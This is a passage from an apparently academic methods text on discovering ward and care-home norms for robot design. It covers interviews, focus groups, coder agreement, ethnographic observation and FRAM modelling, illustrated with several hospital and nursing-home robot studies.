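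Relatives know the norms as visitors. They can tell an interviewer whether staff have ever asked them to leave the room, whether they thought that was fair, and what they would do if a robot came in while they were alone with their mother. A son may accept that a nurse can send him out but feel differently about a robot that asks him to move.

### One at a time or in a group

In a group interview, or focus group, participants also respond to one another. Baillie, in *Exchanging focus groups for individual interviews when collecting qualitative data*, warns against treating focus groups and individual interviews as interchangeable, because group data come from the interaction between participants, while in an individual interview the researcher sets the agenda by asking questions. Staffing sometimes determines the format. Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Working with a robot in hospital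 and long-term care homes*, interviewed staff one at a time where a site couldn't spare more than two people at once.

*Comparing focus groups and individual interviews* (Guest, Namey and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment comparing the two methods. The researchers randomly assigned 350 African-American men in Durham, North Carolina, to a focus group or an individual interview about seeking health care. According to FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a summary by a colleague of the researchers, 310 men took part in 40 focus groups and 40 were interviewed individually. The same person led every session and asked the same 13 questions.

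One question asked for the most common health problems in the community. The interviews produced 31 different problems and the groups 32. Since there were 36 in all, 27 must have come up in both formats. Session for session, the formats did equally well, but the groups needed almost eight times as many men. (The summary's averages, 0.78 problems per interview and 0.80 per group, are these totals divided by 40. They don't mean that a man could think of less than one health problem.)

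The researchers also counted the sessions in which somebody volunteered something sensitive about themselves. All ten kinds of disclosure came up in more groups than interviews, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Mental illness, for example, came up in 15 groups and 6 interviews.

Mental illness came up in a larger share of the groups than of the interviews, but this doesn't show that men open up more in a group. In the interviews, 6 men out of 40, or 15%, mentioned it. If each man in a group had been just as likely to do so, the chance that at least one of 7.75 men would mention it is 1 − 0.85^7.75, or about 72%. Mental illness would then have come up in about 29 groups, almost twice the actual 15. So each man in a group was probably less likely to be the first to raise it than a man interviewed alone was to mention it, though he also had less time to talk. The summary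 suggests that others may find it easier to speak once one man has. That may well be true, but a count of sessions doesn't record how many men spoke in each.

In two smaller comparisons, interviews also produced more points or themes per participant than focus groups or questionnaires. In *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test*, 15 interviewees raised 29 different points, 33 people in five focus groups raised 30, and 32 people who filled in a questionnaire raised 21. Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, consulted patients, relatives, clinicians and policy experts about a new device for brain surgery. They got 58 themes from 17 interviewees, 34 from 18 people in focus groups, and 42 from a survey of 43 people. Talking time explains part of the gap between interviews and focus groups, because the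 team held 28 interviews, most of them an hour long, and five group sessions of 45 minutes.

None of these studies asked about workplace norms. The men in the Durham groups were probably mostly strangers to one another, while colleagues on a ward have to work together the next morning, so a new aide is unlikely to say in front of the head nurse that everyone skips knocking at night. But a group of aides may reveal a norm when one of them admits to something and the others object. Woudstra and colleagues found that groups leaned towards agreement. In the second round, when they mixed the stakeholders, about a quarter of what people did in the conversation was to express agreement or support, which almost never happened in the interviews.

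Their interviews also had a second round, which is a good model for a ward. The interviewer presented each participant with other participants' claims, without names, and asked for a response. The share of themes that more than one stakeholder group addressed rose from 25% to 58%. A physician could respond to an aide's anonymous claim that nobody may enter during washing, and neither would have to contradict the other in person. Matching answers are also evidence of a norm. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* treats expectations that are consistent across people as a reasonably sure sign of one.

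For a robot project I would start with individual interviews, and add group interviews with people of the same rank once there are conflicting answers to discuss.

### From transcripts to themes

Many of these studies use thematic analysis, which the psychologists Braun and Clarke described in 2006. Researchers read the transcripts several times, give each passage relevant to their question a short label, or code, group the codes into themes, and check the themes against the transcripts. Ren and colleagues give an example from their study of telepresence robots, screens on wheels that relatives steer from home to visit a resident. One staff member said that staff can just put the robot in a room and leave the family a window of time to call. The researchers coded this as minimal staff involvement, put that code in a group called independent, real-time communication, and put that group under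 "convenient and user-friendly features".

This suits a study of what helps staff to use a robot. For norms, the remark raises other questions, such as who decides on the window and whether a relative may call during washing, and these are lost when the remark is grouped under a theme. A team looking for norms should begin with codes for the parts of a norm. *Gendered Social Norms, Exceptions, and Sanctions*, a study of nutrition in Nigeria, listed every sanction and exception that participants mentioned, then checked which applied to men, to women or to both. On a ward, the team would check which applied to each role.

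Here is an invented passage from a nurse's interview, split into ten statements, with the codes that two researchers gave them independently.

| Statement | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| You don't walk in on someone who's talking with a family. | Rule | Rule |
| A student did, and Maria took her outside and told her off. | Reaction | Reaction |
| They'd just heard about the scan. | Reason | Reason |
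| It took ages to get them talking again. | Reason | Reason |
| If the patient's bleeding you go in, obviously. | Exception | Exception |
| I'd go in for a late antibiotic too. | Exception | Own practice |
| You knock first, even if the door's open. | Rule | Rule |
| I'd love a robot that fetched the dressings. | View of robots | View of robots |
| It would break down all the time, though. | View of robots | View of robots |
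| And it'd have to wait at the door like the rest of us. | Rule | View of robots |

The coders agree on eight statements out of ten, or 80%. Some of that agreement could be luck, because two people who hand out the same few labels will sometimes match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.8, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, which is found by multiplying the two coders' shares for each label and adding up the results. Coder A used "rule" for 30% of the statements and coder B for 20%, which gives 0.06. "Reaction" adds 0.01, "reason" 0.04, "exception" 0.02 and "view of robots" 0.06, while "own practice" adds nothing because coder A never used it. The total is 0.19, so κ = 0.61 / 0.81, or about 0.75. Researchers usually consider that good, though a real team would calculate κ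 over far more than ten statements.

The two disagreements are more useful than the number. The nurse said that she herself would go in for a late antibiotic, but the transcript doesn't show whether anyone else would accept that. The interviewer should have asked, and still can. The last statement mixes a norm for people ("like the rest of us") with an opinion about a machine, and the coders need to agree on how to split such statements before they go on.

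Some teams don't measure agreement between coders. For *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, one researcher did the initial coding, and the team then discussed the results to question its own interpretations, not to make the codes match. This approach, called reflexive, treats a theme as partly the researcher's own interpretation, so two people needn't arrive at the same one. That is reasonable for a study of how nurses make sense of robots. But if two researchers can't agree on whether a nurse stated an exception, a programmer shouldn't build that exception into a robot. When a team does report agreement, readers should check what kind it is. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 87% agreement between two reviewers, apparently without a correction for chance, but they were scoring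 the quality of published studies, not coding interviews.

### What nurses have said about robots

Trainum and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, eight of which used focus groups and six interviews. The studies examined attitudes, needs and preferences. Nursing staff wanted robots to take over physically demanding work but had mixed feelings about using them for social tasks. More than half of the studies included fewer than ten nursing staff. A developer can learn from this literature which tasks to give a robot, but has to read it closely to find any norms.

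In the 2026 Singapore study, researchers who were themselves nurses interviewed 16 registered nurses from four general medical wards for 60 to 90 minutes each. All 16 were women aged 21 to 32, and most had five years of experience or less. They had seen demonstrations and small pilots but had no sustained experience of working with a robot. They were cautiously optimistic, hoping for help with lifting, turning and fetching water but worrying about malfunctions, cost, their jobs and the loss of human touch. They wanted proper training, during working hours, before they had to use a robot.

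Nearly all of these remarks express attitudes, but a few come closer to norms. One nurse insisted that staff still need to check the robot's work because patient safety depends on it. Another found the idea of a robot that counsels patients "a bit weird" and thought patients would need a human. As a prohibition, that would be weak, closer to "frowned upon" than to "forbidden". It also can't yet be a norm of the ward in Malle and colleagues' sense, because no robot there counsels anyone and so nobody has had to follow it. It may well reflect a norm about who sits with a distressed patient. An interviewer could find out by asking who does that now, and whether anyone would object if a student did it.

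Ren and colleagues held four focus groups and 11 individual interviews with 22 staff from a hospital and four care homes in British Columbia, all of whom had worked alongside a telepresence robot. In the care homes, the robot stayed in a resident's room for two to 12 months, and relatives could call in at any hour. The three questions in the interview guide covered staff's opinion of the robot, what would help or hinder its use, and what resources they needed. Staff praised the training and how easy the robot was to use, but complained about Wi-Fi, the robot's weight and its low volume.

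These answers concern the robot as a piece of equipment, but the incidents that staff mentioned are more useful for finding norms. At one home, a member of staff walked in just as a relative set the robot moving, and nearly stumbled. A daughter worried about calling while staff were giving care. Staff had been afraid that families would watch them through the robot and complain, and some relatives had called in to find it covered, mostly in the early days. These incidents raise questions about norms, such as whether a relative may drive the robot while someone is working in the room, or whether an aide may cover the camera while she washes a resident and has to tell the family. The staff could probably have answered, but an interview guide about what helps and hinders doesn't prompt such questions. The researchers presented the near-stumble as a problem of staffing and coordination.

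Participants in the 2022 focus groups about a care robot also raised concerns, most often about safety, which is a value. To identify the related norms, a moderator would have had to ask what colleagues do on the ward that others consider unsafe, and what the others say to them.

### Where interviews go wrong

People tidy up their answers in interviews, so a nurse who says that everyone knocks may be describing the ward as it ought to be. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have been reluctant to describe problems at their own workplace, that people with good experiences of the robot chose to take part, and that two of the co-authors were staff champions for it at the sites. Asking about one particular day, or using an interviewer with no stake in the robot, makes answers harder to tidy up, but neither can establish whether people do what they say.

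Other rules go unmentioned because they are too familiar. The Singapore interviewers shared a profession with their interviewees, which helped with trust and vocabulary. They recognised that it could also lead both sides to assume a shared understanding, so they asked clarifying questions. An outsider can more easily ask why nobody sits on the bed, and two interviewers, one from the ward's profession and one from outside, would probably do better than either alone. It also helps to ask about newcomers, with questions such as "What do temps always get wrong on their first night?", because experienced staff may no longer notice a rule until a temp breaks it.

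Interviews about robots are especially prone to speculation. When a nurse who has never worked with a robot says that patients would hate it, she is making a prediction, and the Singapore researchers accept that views may change with use. Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking about things that already move around the ward, such as the meal trolley, the floor-cleaning machine, a porter with a bed or a volunteer with the library cart. Staff have definite views on where the meal trolley may stand, and can say who last left it in the wrong place. Their predictions about the robot are still worth keeping if the team labels them as predictions and asks again once the robot has been on the ward for a few weeks.

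## Observing the work as it is done

Interviews can't establish whether people do what they say, so a team also has to watch them work to compare work as imagined (the procedure in manuals and policies) with work as done (what staff do in practice). In *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026) found nurses taking notes on paper on every unit they visited, in a hospital with electronic records. One nurse had folded a sheet of printer paper, divided it into six sections and written a word or two with a checkbox for each patient's tasks. Few nurses would think to mention this in an interview about robots, but a robot that takes its orders only from the electronic record would miss whatever is on that sheet.

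### Shadowing, taking part and writing it down

The simplest technique is shadowing, in which an observer follows one person through a shift, keeps out of the way and asks a short question when there is a pause. The observer in the 2026 study asked nurses to think aloud, but never while they were with patients, and she turned her attention elsewhere when a patient needed privacy. (The paper calls this participant observation, but doesn't mention her doing any nursing work.)

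Participant observation goes further, because the researcher also does some of the work. For *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies and its Implications for Human-Robot-Interaction* (Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues, 2020), one researcher worked as an intern in a German care home for two months. The colleagues who joined her for a few days soon began helping too, especially when this saved a carer from waiting for someone else. An observer who works has less time to write and may come to see the residents as the staff do. But people also correct her mistakes, when they might only smile politely at a visitor's, and those corrections are about the best evidence of a norm that an observer can get.

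Most observers jot down a few words on the spot and write them up the same day. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) explains how people without training in ethnography can describe conversations with robots that went wrong, and its advice suits a ward just as well. The writer sets the scene, tells what happened in order, and only then reflects on why it seemed worth telling. She quotes only words she is sure of. She describes what she observed, such as a smile or a rising tone, and leaves interpretation for later. It is better to write too much at first and cut afterwards.

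"The aide was annoyed about the trolley" is a poor note because nobody can check it later. A better one is "The aide stopped, looked at the trolley, pushed it against the wall with her foot and went on." A colleague who reads this may suggest that the aide was only clearing the way for a wheelchair.

The reflection is the most important part for finding norms. Axelsson and colleagues ask the writer to describe what the people present expected, what happened instead, and what they did next.

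### From what people do to what they demand

An observer records regular behaviour before knowing whether a norm explains it. If carers leave the door ajar 38 of the 40 times they are seen coming out of residents' rooms, they may be following a norm about keeping residents in view, or the doors may not close properly. More counting won't show which explanation is right, so the observer has to wait for the exceptions and watch how people react to them.

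The plainest reaction is a correction, such as a colleague saying "we leave that door open". An apology shows that the person who broke the norm accepts it too, which matters because one strict colleague can't make a norm alone. An excuse ("she asked me to close it") reveals both the norm and an exception to it. A repair, such as going back to open the door, shows what the person should have done. A raised eyebrow is the weakest sign because the observer has to guess what caused it, so she should ask about it afterwards.

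A field note of 30 May 2023 by Georgadarellis and colleagues is good material for practising this kind of observation. A nurse walked a patient's relative out of the unit. She said that nurses don't do that too often, that a patient care technician or another worker does it if they can, and that nurses also just give directions.

The observer saw one nurse escort one visitor. That alone might suggest that nurses escort visitors, but the nurse's remark contradicts this. The remark is more useful because she was accounting for what she had done. People don't usually explain conduct that everyone expects of them, so she may have felt that escorting a visitor needed an explanation. But the observer was asking nurses to comment on their work, and if the observer had just asked "Do you always do that?", the remark is an ordinary answer and tells us much less. The published note doesn't include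 the question, if there was one, so observers should always write down their own words too.

At least three readings fit the note, and each leads the observer to look for something different on her next visit.

| Reading | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A nurse should leave escorting to someone else if anyone is free | A colleague remarks on it, or the nurse apologises to a patient who had to wait |
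| Staff should not let a visitor find the way out without help | Someone stops a visitor who is wandering about, or apologises for only giving directions |
| There is no norm, and technicians usually do it because they have the time | Nurses escort visitors on quiet days and nobody comments |

In Malle and colleagues' notation, the community S in the first reading is the nurses and technicians on this unit, the context C is a visitor leaving while a technician is free, and the action A is a nurse escorting the visitor. The deontic operator would be a prohibition, probably no stronger than "discouraged", but the note records no reaction from which to estimate its force. The only evidence of prevalence is one nurse's word. The note therefore yields a hypothesis, and the team should record it as one. A robot that guides visitors to the exit would be welcome under the first reading, but under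 the second, someone has to find out whether a robot counts as help.

Sometimes a norm becomes noticeable because an expected reaction is missing. In one of the six incidents that Axelsson and colleagues describe, a humanoid robot was giving out information in a conference foyer. One of the researchers was scrolling on its built-in tablet when the robot gestured as it spoke and hit her. It didn't hurt, and the robot went on talking. She concluded that it had broken a norm by hitting her, and had then behaved inappropriately by not acknowledging that it had. Her surprise is good evidence of what she expected, but it doesn't show whether other people expect an apology from a robot.

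### Two months in a care home

Hornecker and colleagues studied how carers in a Weimar care home use lifting machines to move residents between bed and chair. No robot did this kind of work at the time, and they considered a lift the nearest thing to one, because it acts on the resident's body while a carer controls it from close by. On each floor, two or three trained carers per shift looked after 18 to 22 residents, often with an intern or trainee.

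The researcher who worked as an intern soon did nearly every daily task, except for a few such as portioning and handing out medication. Three other researchers took part, one for six days and two for two days each. The team ruled out recording because the residents were so vulnerable. The researchers all wrote long notes and turned them into a shared team diary, using invented names for the residents.

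After seeing the lifts in use many times, the researchers wanted to know what it was like to hang in one. Two carers spent about 90 minutes during a lunch break moving four researchers around an ordinary resident's room. They used a battery-powered sling lift, which hoists a person in a net; an electric aid that raises someone who can stand briefly with support; and a footrest with a handlebar that the carer swivels by hand. Each of the four rode each device once, in one direction. This time the carers agreed to video, and the team filmed from two angles.

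Before raising the net, the carers always said "So! – Now going up" or something very similar, in the same decisive tone, to all four researchers. The "So!" and the short pause after it get the person's attention, and the rest warns them what is about to happen. The carers interrupted their explanations to say it. On the way down, a drawn-out "Sooo" was usually enough. The researchers recognised the tone from their days on the floor, but hadn't noticed then how standardized the wording was.

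The diaries show how staff adapt the talk to the resident. Every day, carers asked one woman, who had had a stroke and was mentally able, whether she wanted to go into her wheelchair or stay in bed. If she chose the wheelchair, they told her when they were putting the net under her and towards whom they would turn her. They didn't describe attaching the net to the machine, since she knew the procedure and could see everything, but they always announced the moment of lift-off so that the sudden rise wouldn't frighten her. They also announced it to residents with advanced dementia who couldn't understand what was going on, and reassured them with a hand on the shoulder or a promise that it would soon be over. One carer said that the sling lift often made a resident with dementia scream and cry, and that explaining every step beforehand could calm her on days when she was more responsive.

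Carers also did many things without announcing them. As a person came down onto the bed, carers slipped their arms under the person's feet and lifted them so that the legs could slide out instead of getting stuck with the knees up. The team noticed these adjustments only when they reviewed the video. Carers speak before a sudden change or something the resident can't see coming, but they make small corrections without comment, as if by accident, so a rule like "announce every movement" would misdescribe what they do.

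There is strong evidence that staff in this home announce the lift, since it comes from two months of daily work as well as from the session. There is also a good reason to announce it. One researcher felt slightly sick when the standing aid moved her or him backwards, at the point where a person can no longer see where they are going. There is weaker evidence that announcing the lift is a norm, in the sense that staff demand it of each other. Hornecker and colleagues don't describe a colleague correcting a carer who forgot the warning. The intern probably could have told them whether this happened, because she had to learn the job. Every team should ask its own participant observer what happened the first time they forgot such a step.

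The paper's main argument is that a lift involves three parties: the carer, the resident and the machine. None of the devices works unless the resident cooperates, even if that only means hanging calmly in the net. Residents cooperate when they feel safe, and the carer makes them feel safe by talking, touching and adjusting, and by visibly knowing how to use the machine. One carer said that residents notice when a colleague is unsure of the device and become anxious themselves. Much research on robots assumes one robot and one user, which leaves out the carer. Hornecker and colleagues therefore want designers to think in terms of human-human-robot interaction.

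Unlike a simple lift, a robot could announce its own movements, for instance by playing a recording of "Now going up", but judging whether an explanation will help that day would be much harder for it. The researchers' belief that robots won't manage such care alone in the near future dates from 2020 and may not always hold, but their observations of what carers do don't depend on it. For a team collecting norms, the three-way view raises the practical question of whether the robot or the carer should warn the resident when the robot does the lifting and the carer stands beside it.

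### Four units of one hospital

Georgadarellis and colleagues covered more settings in less time. Their observer, a mechanical engineer, spent 53 hours over 16 sessions with nursing staff at a large academic medical centre in New England. She visited the emergency department, the medical and surgical intensive care units, the area where patients wait before surgery and wake up after it, and a general medical-surgical floor. Each unit had at least three sessions. Most took place between April and August 2023, with a few more up to October 2024. The team stopped at saturation, when further sessions yield few or no new themes.

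They had planned to look for opportunities for robots as well as barriers, but they saw few robots in use and plenty of barriers, so they analysed only the barriers. Three researchers, two of them nurses by training, coded the notes independently and discussed them until they agreed. They identified 78 barriers in 20 themes and sorted them under people, environment, tools and tasks, a scheme from research on patient safety.

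Many of these are physical. A full rubbish bag lay on the floor in a doorway, Wi-Fi didn't reach the corners of the emergency department, and the units had quite different layouts. Others concern how people behave. A patient asked for a walker and an escort to the toilet, then asked for a wheelchair instead when halfway there. One nurse spent five to ten minutes looking in a supply closet for a small valve, didn't find it, and planned to take one from another item that contained it.

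A team that wants norms has to look for the expectations behind the barriers on such a list. The best candidate comes from a story that the emergency department's nurse manager told the observer. The department had spent $23,000 on tethering cables together so that nurses would stop taking them, and after about 14 days somebody had cut many of them with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put the patient first, even at the expense of other nurses. So the manager upholds one rule and the nurses, if the educator is right, follow another that outweighs it. A robot that fetches equipment would face this conflict the first time a nurse sent it to take something from a colleague's bay.

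The researchers conclude that today's robots are best suited to auxiliary and background work, because bedside care depends on interruptions and changing priorities that robots can't yet interpret reliably. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction based on the nature of the work, since the nurses they watched worked almost entirely without robots.

### After the robot arrives

Observers cannot see how people will treat a robot before it arrives. Its arrival may also disturb norms that the team has already written down, or reveal some that nobody had thought to mention, so the observers have to come back afterwards.

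Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) followed a robot called Temi through its first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona, from mid-April to early June 2023, for about two days a week and five hours a day. Temi moves around on wheels, talks and has a touchscreen. It stood in the dining hall used by the 30 participants, who were all female residents in relatively good health.

The home held a weekly music session. The organiser seated the residents in a circle, took their hands and moved them to the rhythm, and for the last song everyone joined hands. When the robot Temi was added, the organiser had to stay beside it to operate it and could no longer hold anyone's hands, so the session went back to running without it. An observer who had visited only before Temi came would have noted the hand-holding as a pleasant custom. Removing the robot restored the hand-holding, which shows that contact mattered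 more to the people running the session than the robot did. This may still have been the organiser's own preference, and asking the residents a few questions would have helped to settle whether it was.

The robot can also give rise to new norms. One morning the carer in charge of Temi left it switched on and went to work elsewhere, curious to see what it would do. A few minutes later, a colleague called her on the walkie-talkie to come and turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following someone around the room and ignoring commands. The call corrected the carer and suggests a new norm that whoever switches the robot on stays with it. A single call doesn't establish the norm, but an observer would know to watch for similar corrections.

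Carers had to program Temi's dialogue, fix its faults and rephrase residents' questions, so nearly every conversation involved a carer, a resident and the robot. Ramirez-Nethersole recognised this as the three-way pattern that Hornecker and colleagues had described. When carers were busy, these conversations didn't happen. Over time, Temi mostly stood switched off at the back of the room, and one resident thought it had been lost. It seemed to fit in better when used for video calls with relatives, which didn't compete with anything the home already did.

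*Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (Nettleton, Brown and colleagues, 2024) follows the trial of a robot on a neurological ward in Helsinki. Välkky has a torso, arms, hands and a moving head, and a nurse operates it from a special chair with a virtual reality headset and joysticks. In focus groups in May 2023, nurses were proud and excited. Once training began, the network kept failing, most of the nurses felt sick in the headset, and one said that it was "quite limited what I can do with it". The engineers acted quickly on complaints, sometimes overnight, and by the later stages the staff's commitment had recovered and they had grown fond of the robot. Researchers who visited only once could have reported enthusiasm or disappointment, depending on the week.

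These are attitudes, but the fieldwork also contains reactions that bear on norms. A nurse reported that patients were comfortable when he came with the robot. When the roboticist accompanied it, wearing no uniform, one patient asked, "Where is the nurse?" The question works like a correction, since the patient evidently expected a nurse at the bedside. The nurse thought the robot might be able to work alone once patients knew it. He was in effect predicting that the norm will weaken, which only later observation can test. There is already some sign of this, since patients who hesitated at first chatted with Välkky at a second or third meeting. One handed it the TV remote control, and another recommended it a book.

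The ward also applied an existing rule to Välkky, which had to put on protective clothing before entering. A designer sewed mitts to fit its hands. A patient in his eighties told the researchers that he would find it repulsive if Välkky fed him, but then said it would make a difference if a nurse were operating it and he could talk with her while he ate. He seems to have objected less to the robot's hands than to eating without company. A survey item on "robots feeding patients" would have missed this unless its writers had thought of remote operation.

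Colleagues may also start to hold each other to new standards around a robot. For *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues ran a snack delivery robot in an American university building for four months in 2011, with 21 employees who each used it for up to two months. They report that as employees came to treat the robot as a member of the workplace, they developed protective norms and showed politeness and even jealousy. One participant sometimes felt like grabbing the snack and walking away, but felt bad about it and stayed to talk. Another ran out of a meeting with the boss after hearing the robot come down the hall. These effects may not carry over to a hospital ward, since this was an office with free snacks and much of the robot's appeal came from scripted small talk. But a ward team would want to know if nurses were leaving handovers because the robot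 had arrived.

Participants in that study said their excitement wore off after two or three encounters. In Barcelona the robot lost its place within weeks, and in Helsinki opinions were still changing after three months. It therefore seems sensible to observe in the first days, after a few weeks, and when staff have stopped talking about the robot, using the same list of situations each time.

### What an observer misses

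Each of these studies covers one site or one organisation, so the results may not hold elsewhere. In their editorial for a *Special Issue on Ethnography in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Hasse, Trentemøller and Sorenson (2019) mention a study of a South Korean robot that people rejected in Finland and accepted in Denmark. One ward is far too few to predict how hospitals in general will receive a robot. But if the team wants to learn the norms of the ward where the robot will work, that ward is the right one to study, and the limit matters only if someone applies the results elsewhere.

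A second problem is that observers notice what their training has prepared them for. The engineer in New England recorded tangled lines, dead spots in the Wi-Fi and a scanner that wouldn't work. Georgadarellis and colleagues brought nurses into the analysis because, they admit, someone without a health care background may have missed the reasons behind nurses' decisions. Ramirez-Nethersole, who had no formal training in robotics or care, says that this made open conversation easier but that she had to work for people's trust. She also helped residents use the robot, so she partly caused some of what she observed.

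Observers miss some norms altogether because their access is limited. An observer who looks away when a patient needs privacy will learn little about washing and toileting, where the strictest norms probably apply. The Weimar intern saw this work because she was doing it herself. The New England team observed only day shifts, and unit leaders helped choose whom the team followed.

People also behave differently when someone is watching, which Georgadarellis and colleagues list among their limitations. Ramirez-Nethersole suspects that residents and staff were kinder about Temi because they knew it was a pilot and wanted it to succeed. Working as an intern for two months reduces the problem, since few people can keep up their best behaviour for that long in front of someone who shares the work. A team can estimate the size of the effect on a given ward only by comparing its notes with other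 evidence.

An observer's presence interferes less with finding norms than with measuring how often staff follow them. If a nurse knocks at every door while the observer is there and at half of them otherwise, the observer will overestimate how common knocking is, perhaps badly. But the nurse knocks in front of the observer because she knows that people expect it, so the norm exists even though she doesn't always follow it. Observation is more misleading when staff put on a show of something that only management wants. A good way to find out is to ask an aide in private whether she would mind if a colleague didn't do it.

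### Notes that others can check

Engineers often distrust ethnographic evidence. Hasse and colleagues report hearing that ethnography is merely anecdotal and that a single study can't support scientific conclusions. They reply that fieldwork is more than looking, because theory guides what the researcher attends to, and her understanding changes as she learns what matters to the people she studies with. This is fair, but it won't satisfy a programmer who has to decide whether a robot may enter a room, because she can't inspect the researcher's judgment.

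She can inspect a written incident. Axelsson and colleagues propose adding vignettes, short, detailed accounts of a single event, to counts and questionnaires. They claim only that a vignette shows that something happens, not how often. That is enough for many purposes. If a patient has once asked where the nurse is, the developers know they have to plan for the question. A vignette also separates the event from the writer's interpretation, so a reader can accept the event but dispute the norm, as with the nurse who walked the visitor out.

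The weakness is that the writer chooses which events to tell, and a reader can't see the ones she left out. She may also remember an event in a way that suits her conclusion. The shared diary in Weimar partly remedies this, because four people wrote about the same home and could compare entries, but readers of the paper see only excerpts. Georgadarellis and colleagues went further and published an example field note for each of their 78 barriers in an appendix. Axelsson and colleagues likewise suggest putting vignettes into supplementary material, because a conference paper doesn't have room for them.

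Publishing detail also lets readers catch mistakes. Ramirez-Nethersole writes in one place that she recorded and transcribed all her interviews, and in another that the residents who agreed to be interviewed asked her not to record. Readers can't resolve the contradiction, but they know to be careful with the exact wording of the quotations. Those residents also asked to read her notes and remove whatever they wished. A ward team could offer the same to everyone who appears in its notes. It would probably lose a few of its best entries, but staff would correct others, and each correction would be more evidence of what they expect of each other.

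## Checking one method's results against another's

Once a team has interviewed people on a ward and watched them work, its transcripts and field notes will differ in places. Every nurse may have said that staff disinfect their hands before touching a wound, while the notes record several who didn't. Some of these differences come from the team's mistakes, but others show that people state a rule they don't follow, which a robot's developers need to know.

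Work as imagined (the procedure in the manual) often differs from work as done, and neither is automatically the better guide for a robot. Staff may skip a step because they are in a hurry, or because the manual's writers never tried that step with a frightened patient. An interview can capture either version, since a nurse asked how she changes a dressing may describe what she did that morning or what she learned in training.

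### Twenty-eight wound dressings in Munich

Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026), in *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, studied this difference because they want to build a robot to help nurses and doctors change dressings after surgery. They cite a published guide with eight steps: prepare the material, disinfect your hands, remove the old dressing, disinfect your hands again, clean the wound, apply a sterile dressing, fix it in place, and throw away the waste. Guides like this include little about the assistant, who opens sterile packages and hands over their contents so that the person treating the wound doesn't touch the outside of a package with gloves meant for the wound.

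The researchers observed 28 dressing changes on a general surgical ward in Munich, on patients recovering from gallbladder removal or abdominal wall hernia repair. They fitted the dressing trolley with a scanner and scanned the package of every item used, which gave them a list of 19 kinds of item. Small wound dressings were at the top of the list and clamps, which staff needed for only one type of drain, were near the bottom. Changes that needed fewer kinds of material tended to be shorter. A developer can use the list to decide which packages the robot should learn to open first.

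Communication was harder to record. Observers tend to notice striking exchanges and miss subtle ones, so the researchers used a keyboard that stored the time of each key press. At first they had one key each for when the care provider, the assistant and the patient talked. They gave this up after a few dressings because the provider and the patient talked almost constantly, about the wound but also about family and the weather, which obscured the few words to or from the assistant. They revised the keys over four cycles and ended with nine, including keys for a request from the provider, a question from the assistant, the provider waiting for the assistant, the assistant waiting with material in hand, and either of them fetching something. The keys for waiting let them record handovers in which nobody spoke.

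They then used the functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM, to turn the observations into a model of the workflow. FRAM is a way of describing work as done. The analyst breaks the work into functions, meaning things that somebody does, and describes each function by up to six aspects. For the function "hand over a swab", these might be:

- Input, which starts the function: the provider asks for a swab, or the wound comes into view.
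- Output, the result: the provider has the swab.
- Precondition, which must hold beforehand: somebody has opened the package without touching what is inside.
- Resource, what the function needs or uses up: a swab and saline solution.
- Control, which governs how people do it: the hygiene guideline.
- Time, any limit on when: after the old dressing is off.

The analyst links two functions wherever the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. "Open the package" supplies the precondition for "hand over a swab", so opening the package late delays the handover. "Resonance" refers to small variations in several functions that combine into a large effect.

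The Munich model groups the assistant's work into five blocks: removing the dressing, cleaning the wound, removing a drain, dressing the drain site, and applying a standard dressing. Within a block, the assistant gets, opens and hands over materials all at once, or one by one as the provider asks for them. The model also specifies whether a step needs all the listed materials or any one of them. An experienced assistant who knows that cleaning comes next brings the swabs and the forceps together, so the provider has one less request to make.

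This is convenient for programmers because each function can become something the robot can do. But FRAM has no aspect for deontic force. An analyst could enter both "keep the swab sterile" and "don't talk over the provider" under the control aspect, and the diagram would not show that breaking one makes people far angrier than breaking the other. A team that uses FRAM to find norms has to add each norm's force separately, along with who objects when somebody breaks it.

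### Which rules came from watching and which from asking

Stabenow and colleagues learned about the assistant's manners mostly by observation. Assistants seldom spoke, and many handovers were silent. Typically, the assistant stood next to the provider for a moment with the material ready, and the provider reached for it. This would have been hard to learn from interviews alone, since few people could say where they stand when they hand somebody a swab.

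The team then interviewed a medical student with experience of wound dressing, a senior physician and a hygiene expert. The team based its questions on what it had observed, and asked why the work differed from the official procedure. The interviews confirmed that assistants say little to the provider, and revealed that they do this to avoid interrupting.

Here the two methods support each other. The observations show that assistants are quiet, and the interviews suggest that people expect them to be. The support would be stronger if the interviewers had first asked what a bad assistant does and waited to see whether anyone mentioned talking, because people easily agree with a pattern that a researcher has described to them.

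Another rule came only from the interviews. All three interviewees liked the idea of a robot that acts without being asked, but they wanted it to phrase its prompts as suggestions. Patients will overhear a robot's corrections and might question a practitioner who ignores one. The hygiene expert proposed that the robot speak before anyone approaches the patient, going through the necessary items as in a surgical time-out, the short pause in which a team checks the requirements before an operation. At the bedside, it would then communicate mostly without words.

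This advice is sensible, but it rests on a prediction about patients, none of whom the researchers interviewed. Some patients might well prefer to hear that the robot had noticed a contaminated glove. Stabenow and colleagues also ran no survey, so we don't know how many of the ward's staff would agree with the three interviewees. They don't mention a nurse among the three, although nurses also change dressings. The developers could treat "assistants keep quiet during the dressing" as a likely norm of this ward and "prompts should be suggestions" as a proposal to try out.

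### Is talk evidence of conduct?

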